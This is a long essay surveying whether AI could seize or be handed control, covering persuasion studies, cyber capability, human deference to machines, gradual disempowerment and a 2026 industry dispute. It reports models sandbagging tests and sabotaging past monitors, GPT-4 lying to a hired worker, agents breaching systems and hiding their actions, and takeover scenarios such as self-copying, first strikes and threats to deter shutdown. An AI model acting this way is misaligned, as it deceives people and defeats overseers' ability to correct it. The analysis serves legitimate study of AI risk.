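Researchers have studied persuasion more thoroughly than any other proposed route. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, averaging nine minutes, in which the model tried to change their mind. Those who talked to the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved almost 12 points compared with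 people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Telling a model to argue from information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training a model with ten times as much computing added only about 1.6 points, less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate.

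Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. They also hired canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and ran a tournament to find talented amateurs. All three groups competed against leading AI models for cash prizes, and the people they were trying to persuade were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

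| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still led by about four points. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

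This modestly supports the chess-master defence. In 2025 the researchers had suggested that AI could out-persuade even elite humans because it can produce so much information so quickly, and they were right about the result without having to predict the arguments. But they had identified and measured the source of the advantage. It came more from the quantity of information than from deep insight into the listener, so it only weakly supports the idea that a machine could be clever enough to talk anyone into anything.

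The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had vanished. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from a stranger. It is easier for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already consult to get their attention. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

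To take control of a society, an AI would have to get people to act against their own interests or their orders, and to keep doing so while others told them to stop. That would take far more influence than getting people to agree more strongly with a policy. Swinging an election would also fall short of control, because it would only change who holds office.

An AI might only need to persuade a few people in the right jobs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could persuade people to leave it plugged in. This seems easier than persuading an army to mutiny, because the engineers would only have to do nothing, and their employer would be making money from the machine. But the engineers would know they were talking to an AI and could ask a colleague for a second opinion. The experiments did not test anyone in that position.

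### Breaking into computers

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the model meets the "Critical" threshold.

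Astra seems to be better behaved than the model before it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it is harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without getting caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that only selected testers would at first have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

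These tests measure whether a model can break into a system, but taking control also requires keeping access while the owners try to remove it. The owners can take steps that no software can block, such as pulling out cables. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. An AI system could be more persistent than those hackers, since many copies could attack many places at once and try again the next day. There are only so many repair crews, and some modern systems can no longer be run by hand.

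Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, as OpenAI says it hopes they will. That helps less if the defenders' own model is misbehaving. An escaped model would also need somewhere to run. The largest models need expensive computers, whose owners would probably notice unauthorized use.

### Money and hired help

An AI without a body can pay people to do things for it. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, after telling the worker that it had poor eyesight. Many people already work for clients they have never met, so an AI employer need not seem strange.

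In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into giving discounts. Today's models are much more capable. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus, some of which they could donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by less than 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

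Financial markets are one possible source of larger sums. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that a superintelligence could use its analytical ability to make money there. It might do well, but it would be competing with firms that also use AI, and large profits attract attention from banks and tax authorities. Even several billion dollars is small compared with a large country's military budget.

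An AI's money also buys less once people know what the money is for. A worker who thinks they are assembling laboratory equipment may quit on learning that their employer is an escaped AI, and a court can freeze the AI's accounts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, Sable avoids this by hiding its existence, which it must keep secret from everyone it hires for as long as it needs them.

The AI might instead look for allies who know it is an AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI could offer copies of itself to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. Cortés found allies in much the same way. A government that accepted would have its own reasons to protect the AI, so shutting it down would mean confronting a state. But the government would also expect to be in charge, so the AI would still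 have to escape that government's control.

### Factories and weapons

No one has run an experiment in which an AI system commands factories or weapons against their owners' wishes, so the evidence is about how much people are already willing to automate. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to this. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to automate part of the decision to retaliate. A weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want a similar system. Faster warfare also leaves people less time to decide, and in a crisis they may rely too heavily on a machine's output.

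An AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe by mistake, even if it had no goals. But to rule people, it would need to use force selectively and for years. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to that, and using them would probably destroy the power stations and factories that the system relied on. Threatening to use them might work better, but officials would have to believe that the system would carry out the threat.

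Ordinary policing and soldiering take large numbers of people, or robots in their place. In *AI 2027*, the government converts car factories to build the robots, as the United States did for war production in the Second World War. People ran that wartime conversion, and it was fast. The AI gets its army because officials order one, so this part of the scenario depends less on how clever the AI is than on whether governments would give a single system that much authority.

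### Could a machine do without people?

Even a brilliant plan would depend on buying and making physical goods. The most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. An AI that killed or scattered the people who provide these things would soon stop running.

In an article that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, the AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on people as fundamentally as we depend on oxygen-producing plants. They say that a takeover would require a fully automated economy, and that such an economy is a long way off.

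Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. Their examples are market trading, shaping public opinion, impersonating people and hacking. But a machine that made money by trading would still have to pay people to make chips, and deception and impersonation also work through people. These examples describe ways to get humans to keep supplying the machine, and they do not show that it could manage without them.

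The objection is therefore a strong argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against domination. Farmers depend on their cattle and still decide what happens to them. A machine that needed electricians would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to give them a say in decisions. It would also have a reason to end its dependence as soon as robots could do the work.

Fearon raises a different kind of physical obstacle. He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from an enemy trying to find and destroy them, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues mention the opposing view that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but people could use it to dismiss any obstacle, including real ones.

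### AI systems against AI systems

LeCun's suggestion that a second machine could stop the first is now ordinary practice in a limited form. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read Astra's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. The results with Astra suggest that these monitors help but are not enough alone, especially as models get better at controlling what they write down.

A world with many powerful AI systems would be harder to take over than one with a single system far ahead of the rest. An AI seeking control would have to defeat the others or persuade them to cooperate. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal because each prefers a share of the future to a war. Real systems would need to be able to trust each other's promises to do the same. Copies of the same model may cooperate more easily because they are likely to share goals.

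Competition between AI systems, which is supposed to protect against misaligned AI, could also produce it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. People might remove safeguards from their own AI to help it keep up. Butler's scholar had a similar fear, that nobody could safely stop improving machines.

### How many chances would people get?

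Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. (He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues combine remarks like these into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

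1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to step in.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues think every checkpoint after the first comes too late. By definition, a superintelligence is far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could hack into weapons systems it had not been given, store copies of itself in many places, and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. It could also threaten such damage to deter people from intervening.

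This reply depends heavily on the definition. A machine far better than people at persuasion could not necessarily persuade anybody of anything, just as one far better at forecasting could not necessarily predict the weather a year ahead. It also depends on the assumption that nothing dangerous happens until the machine is superintelligent. If abilities grow gradually, weaker systems may make failed attempts that people can learn from. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI expecting to be shut down might have an incentive to strike first. An AI that struck too early would probably lose, although people might not recognise what had happened.

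Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence, more promising. It works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and all agree to stop. The researchers doubt that either condition will be met. New abilities often surprise developers, who understand little about how their systems work, and no leading AI company stopped work when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023.

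The release of Astra is a small test of both doubts. OpenAI recognised the dangerous ability before release, which is better than Swoboda and colleagues expected, and paused the internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks after its first warning, it released the model. OpenAI would say, with some justification, that the checkpoint had worked, because the company had added safeguards in the meantime. But a company that treats each checkpoint as a list of precautions to complete will eventually pass every checkpoint.

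The checkpoint argument also assumes that people who have an opportunity to intervene will be able to use it. The committee in *AI 2027* reaches a checkpoint, knows what is at stake, and votes to continue. People may also pass checkpoints willingly, by agreeing to one useful contract after another, without any machine trying to trick them.

Several weak safeguards can together give strong protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends "defence-in-depth", which means using several independent protections so that one can work when another fails. It gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together do far more than any of them alone. If four barriers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, only one attempt in ten thousand would get through. Unlike a virus, however, an AI agent might deliberately look for weaknesses. If it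 could find a flaw common to all four barriers, or persuade the one manager who can switch them all off, it would succeed much more often.

### What the official assessments conclude

Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report judges that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says that AI could come to operate outside anyone's control if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. It adds that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

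That judgement predates both Astra and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also comes with a warning that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, and that a search that finds no danger does not establish that the danger is low.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations and co-chaired by Bengio, examined the Hugging Face breach in September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide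 what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

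## Would people hand over control willingly, and should they?

People could give AI systems control without any hacking or deception. Companies, governments and individuals have ordinary reasons to let AI do more of their work, and their separate choices could together disempower humanity even if every AI system did what its owner asked. There is fairly good evidence that people defer to machines, but much less evidence that they could never take control back. Some people in the AI industry also think humanity ought to hand over control to a wise enough machine, and the heads of leading AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026.

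### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that none of these systems can run without people. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought.
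2. If AI supplies these instead, that pressure weakens, and people also find it harder to steer the systems on purpose.
3. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to lobby for laws that increase them.
5. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

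About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and about 70% is consumer spending. To make money, companies therefore usually have to hire people and sell to people. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. But AI systems that write and spread ideas could keep such an ideology going with few human believers.

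Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on a state. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. It could save $5 billion a year by closing schools, but if worse schooling eventually cuts workers' earnings and spending by a tenth, it loses $8 billion a year in taxes. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and $85 billion comes from a few AI companies and only $15 billion from workers. The same fall in earnings and spending costs the government $1.5 billion, so closing the schools saves money. The government's incentives have changed even though no machine has disobeyed anyone. Ministers would also worry less about a general strike and more about a single AI company threatening to move abroad.

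Some countries already live on money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil producers. In Qatar, citizens pay no tax on their wages and receive generous benefits, but they have little say in who governs them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that because such states depend less on their citizens, they can ignore them more easily.

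But Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. It also still taxes wages heavily. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Other political scientists, such as Michael Ross, do find that oil helps dictators stay in power, especially since the 1970s. Oil money may therefore do more to help rulers avoid sharing power than to take power from voters who already have it.

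AI could weaken citizens' position more than oil does. Even a dictator with plenty of oil needs soldiers, police and clerks, who might refuse orders or join a revolt. If AI did those jobs too, the government would lose another reason to keep people content.

### AI only has to be cheap enough

None of this requires AI to be wiser than people. An employer may replace a bookkeeper with an AI system that is slightly worse at the job but costs a tenth as much. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI to produce stories, songs and pictures because it is cheap and can suit individual tastes, although the best human artists are often better. Likewise, the government in the example only needs the AI companies to be profitable.

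The argument holds only if AI can do a very wide range of work. When earlier machines took over weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other jobs, and they could do so again if AI left enough for them to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that is right, rising wages in the early years would not prove that workers are safe.

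People might also lose influence while becoming richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The relative kind seems much easier to reach, since it only requires AI to make a growing share of economic decisions. It would also be harder to notice, because the usual measures of prosperity would look excellent.

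### Why not just refuse?

A company worried about handing control to AI could keep people in charge, but it might lose business to a competitor that didn't. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition is a form of natural selection. Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others, whether or not those things are alive. There are many different AI systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies keep those that serve them best.

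Hendrycks expects selection to favour companies that let AI act without waiting for human approval. Like the scholar in Butler's *Erewhon*, he thinks people who hold back will lose out to people who don't. He also expects selection to shape the AI systems themselves. If a system that deceives people or holds on to resources gets better results, more companies will use it and developers will copy it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this second claim, because it applies even if every AI system is obedient.

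Customers' selection of AI systems may be more like dog breeding than natural selection, and breeders have produced very obedient dogs. However, breeders can see how a dog behaves, whereas a customer may be unable to tell an honest AI system from one that hides its mistakes. Competition also doesn't always punish caution. Airlines could save money by flying with fewer safety checks, but the law forbids it, so careful airlines don't go out of business. Laws could do the same for AI within one country, but this is harder between countries, particularly for weapons, because no government can force its rivals to follow its laws.

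### Can voters, law and ownership hold?

People can still vote after they stop paying taxes. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in many countries treat them with great care because they turn out at elections. A country whose citizens all lived on the profits of AI could remain a democracy too, as long as its elections still decided who governed.

But pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work, and many have spent decades paying taxes and acquiring property. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost no one's work was needed. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one system to repair another can just move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend entirely on the state instead of on employers. This would give the government economic influence over them when they no longer had any over it.

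Ownership could help, since people with shares in AI companies would receive income without having to work. But owners who cannot understand a company's decisions would struggle to control it, and their shares have value only while courts enforce their rights. Law has a similar weakness because it depends on whoever writes, interprets and enforces it. A minister might still sign every bill but ask an AI system which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

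These replies describe how the safeguards could fail but don't show that they will. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest and political conflict. There are already signs of such feedback. A Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

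Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but the timing matters. Workers can strike effectively while employers still need them, and soldiers can refuse orders while the government has no replacements. Prosperity might encourage people to wait until they have lost most of their influence, and by then they may be less able to act even if they care more about the problem.

### How readily people defer to machines

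One common safeguard is to let AI advise while a person decides. It works only if the person overrules the AI when it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. Expertise helped, but even experts often followed wrong suggestions.

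People may also follow a machine they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room and then staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Some may have guessed that the emergency was staged, in which case following the robot was reasonable.

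Other experiments found that people trust machines too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) showed that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the program was more accurate. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found nearly the opposite: people gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. These participants had usually not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Experienced forecasters gave its advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

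Dietvorst and colleagues found a way to reduce the distrust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were much more willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This finding is useful to anyone who wants people to use accurate tools, but it also suggests that a small, mostly symbolic amount of control could be enough to make people comfortable handing over the rest.

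In *European Tech Insights* (2021), IE University in Spain reported that 51% of the Europeans it surveyed favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% opposed the idea in the United Kingdom. Many respondents may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Americans in the Rutgers survey were far more reluctant when asked about particular decisions, such as who gets parole.

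All of this evidence concerns advice or hypothetical questions. It suggests that people might approve AI decisions without much thought, but it doesn't show that they would give up the power to change their minds. That difference matters because a country that delegates decisions badly can correct its mistake if it can still take them back.

### The case for a wiser ruler

Some people in the AI industry think that handing over many decisions to AI would be right. As Mills (2026) describes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, they argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars. If statistics show that these cars are safer, they argue, people who insist on driving put others at risk for the sake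 of feeling in control.

The argument for handing over control has force. Human governments have started needless wars and let preventable famines happen. When a minister rejects better advice and people die as a result, it doesn't help them that a human made the decision. People also already leave decisions to those who know more. Most patients don't choose their own anaesthetic, and many countries let a central bank set interest rates.

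But cars are an unusually easy case. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, investigators can count them, and the passenger still chooses the destination. In politics, people often disagree about the goals themselves, such as how much freedom to give up for safety or how much tax the rich should pay, so an AI system that knew every relevant fact would still have to take sides. Central banks are a better comparison, but parliament can still replace the governor or change the law. These examples support letting a wiser system make many decisions, but not letting it make them irrevocably.

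Another, much gloomier defence of AI rule comes from an unnamed employee of a big AI company, quoted by Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity*. He expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently, which he says is not his preferred outcome but is much better than everyone dying. He may be right about that, but the comparison justifies handing over control only if there is no third option, and he assumes that nobody can stop the development of superintelligence.

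### A kind master is still a master

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky is said to have remarked that if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Elon Musk has recently repeated his own version, in which people become "like pet Labradors". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that people should refuse to become pets.

Many researchers who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it would care about people's interests. Sparrow replies that people still would not be free. He draws on Pettit's idea that a power to interfere is domination even if it is never used. A superintelligence powerful enough to protect people from everything could also override any of their choices, and they could not stop it. Its kindness would make their lives pleasant, but only because it allowed them to live that way. Sparrow concludes that if research might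 really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do that research at all.

A designer might answer that a truly friendly AI could not interfere at will because it would be *unable* to act against people's interests. This would remove the threat of cruelty but probably not the domination. On Pettit's account, people need a check that they control themselves, and here the only check would be the machine's own character, which its designers would have chosen once, for everybody. If their grandchildren wanted something different, they would have to hope the machine would allow it.

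Domination may not always be the worst option. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a kind master in return for a cure, and people who already live under a brutal government might be freer from daily interference under a friendly AI. Sparrow shows that AI rule would do serious harm even if everything went well, but he doesn't show that no benefit could outweigh it. The harm would be permanent, though, and many of those harmed would not have been born when others agreed to it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because a free choice should not put an end to all later free choices. Giving up the freedom of one's descendants seems even harder to justify.

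Sparrow's argument depends on the machine's power more than on its intelligence. Even a fairly stupid system would dominate people if it controlled their food and weapons and nobody could remove it. Superior intelligence matters because it could make the system harder to remove and gives people a reason to put it in charge.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported that top AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. Her sources said the view was that humanity should surrender *some* decision-making power to superintelligent AI, though the headline was about "surrendering human free will". People who knew about the company's internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that people will end up giving authority to such systems, and that doing so safely would often be better than struggling to keep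 it.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of AI that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using criteria derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

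The rival executives did not mention Anthropic by name. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month.

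Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman had used. Axios stood by its report.

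Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable for many such tasks and would save many lives. But Amodei said companies might need to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, and restrict how far AI builds the next generation of AI by itself. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

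None of the three executives wants AI to govern, and all of their companies are building systems that do more and more work unaided. They also seem to hold similar views on AI that improves itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling this process if nothing constrained it. It adds that Anthropic had said earlier in November that letting Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight and understanding would be unsafe. Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

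The clearest difference among the executives is that Amodei has named important decisions he would give to AI, while Wang and Altman spoke in general terms about keeping people in charge. The employees in Mills's report hold a different position from all three if they want AI to have authority as well as tasks, but she quotes none of them, so it is hard to tell how far they would go.

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial matches what Amodei has always said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Most of the remarks that Mills collected concern particular tasks, but the one about distributing resources is harder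 to describe that way, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. Amodei described it as one possibility and did not recommend it, but The Straits Times noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

His distinction would rule out an official transfer of power to a machine. It offers less protection against what Kulveit and colleagues describe, where AI takes over one task after another until elected officials understand little of what they approve. Drafting a tax law, estimating its effects and deciding which companies to audit are all tasks that could be handed over this way. A more useful test might be whether people could take a task back without more disruption than they would accept. A city can put drivers back in its buses much more easily than a country can replace every official who once knew how to run its tax system.

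Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all. In his view, companies have already made that decision and ask the public only how to adjust the result. Amodei has called for legislation and for joint oversight by democratic governments, but Lovely is right that neither amounts to asking voters first. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

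Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take charge of companies and governments a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he thinks people in the industry share it because they believe this future is inevitable, not because they believe it is good. In a lecture he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he urged his audience to reject it. He noted in the published version that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

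The belief that AI will end up in charge can help make itself true. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Engineers who are sure AI will take over have little reason to turn down work on it, nor do companies have much reason to stop if they are sure their rivals will continue. Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz, says some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

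## Would machines rule, or the people who own them?

When a government or company hands decisions to an AI system, it also gives power to whoever controls that system. Some critics therefore think that talk of machines ruling humanity distracts from the real danger, which is people using machines to rule other people. They have a strong case, because a small group with obedient AI could seize a country without any machine rebelling. But machines could still take over, since a ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have few people to help if the AI stopped obeying.

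### Wiener and the governing machine

In December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reviewed *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener's book setting out his new field. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), the review had a sensational title that means "towards the governing machine". The reviewer, Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar, imagined a machine that would gather information about markets, production and average human psychology, and work out what a population would probably do next. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every political contest, so it could beat anyone by offering a choice between "immediate ruin" and "planned co-operation".

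Dubarle doubted that anyone could build this machine soon, because in politics people keep changing the rules and reacting to results. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most people either were too ignorant to resist a skilled player or let a few people decide for them.

Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised). He wrote that Dubarle's machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. He thought the real danger was that people would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders, he added, might gain similar control without machines, through techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them.

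Machines are no longer as crude as they were in 1950, so their weakness is now a poor reason for comfort. Wiener himself wrote only that this weakness had saved people "so far", and by 1960 he was worried about machines that learn and act too fast for their operators to correct. His point about people has lasted better, because a more capable governing machine is also more useful to its owner.

### Companies as the model for dangerous AI

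Wiener also counted armies and corporations as machines, made of "flesh and blood", when they use people as cogs and levers. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that an AI could be clever enough to do this and never ask whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that companies already behave this way. The people in charge of a company can ask whether its actions are a good idea, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He thinks technology billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude. He worries far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about such an AI.

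Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that two things being alike doesn't show that one of them will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that is no reason to think engineers will never build one.

Alexander is right that Chiang's explanation of why some people believe in dangerous superintelligence doesn't show that they are wrong. Chiang's comparison helps their case a little, since companies are powerful systems that pursue a narrow goal at other people's expense without malice. But a company needs staff, who can leak documents, strike or refuse to do something, while the strawberry AI has none.

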